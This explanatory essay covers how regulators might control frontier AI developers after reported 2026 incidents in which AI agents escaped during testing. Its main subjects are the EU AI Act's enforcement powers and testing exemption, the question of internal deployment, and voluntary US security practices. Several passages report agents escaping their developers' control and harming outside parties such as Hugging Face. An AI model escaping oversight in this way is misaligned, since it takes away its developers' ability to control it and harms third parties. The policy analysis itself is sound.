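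Training the most advanced AI takes large datacentres, and inspecting them intrudes on far fewer people than recording everyone. But if dangerous models become small enough for home computers, datacentre inspections would miss them, and governments would have to choose between accepting the risk and watching people much more closely.

### Known developers

An advanced AI model normally comes from a known company with offices, customers and assets, so a regulator can tell the company what to do before the model escapes. Terrorist groups aren't registered companies, and people who write malware usually hide their names. People who picture a rogue AI as a fugitive or a virus tend to start their analysis at the escape, when the developer has already lost much of its control.

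The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among these risks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate developers, order them to correct problems and fine them (Soares, 2026, *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*).

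After that summer's escapes, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Commission's AI Office some documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office thought these were insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. By 6 December the Commission had not announced any. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

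The companies may have a strong legal defence, because the incidents happened during testing. The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", as quoted in Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. Barry Scannell, a lawyer cited in Bot Mutiny, thinks the exemption plainly applies. He argues that an escape from a test can hardly be called "putting into service", and that the law's drafters never foresaw this problem.

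An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission reportedly compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. This comparison is more useful than one to a computer virus because it draws attention to the laboratory's owner.

The exemption may cover some of OpenAI's agents but not others. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, so it's harder to argue that their testing took place before the model reached the market. There is also a dispute over whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out four readings of the Act that would include them, along with the objections. If regulators lose this argument, the law would apply least clearly during testing, when a model's safeguards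 may be off.

The ten practices recommended by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA are voluntary. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls them the most detailed federal guidance on securing AI test environments. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that they leave victims of rogue AI agents exposed. The practices include coordinating with affected parties, but a victim can't force a company to follow voluntary advice. Older laws may give victims more leverage. Bot Mutiny reports that a nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

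The threat of lawsuits gives developers too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't pay more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. The threat of being sued would therefore justify only 1% of the precautions that the danger warrants. Regulators can require the rest before anyone is harmed.

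Such rules also have gaps. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) notes that the AI Act covers foreign companies that sell AI in the EU, and quotes a member of the European Parliament who fears the US government will treat enforcement as an attack on American business. The Act gives Europe much less power over a developer that sells nothing there. Regulators also have to act before a company releases an open-weight model, because the company can't recall the weights afterwards.
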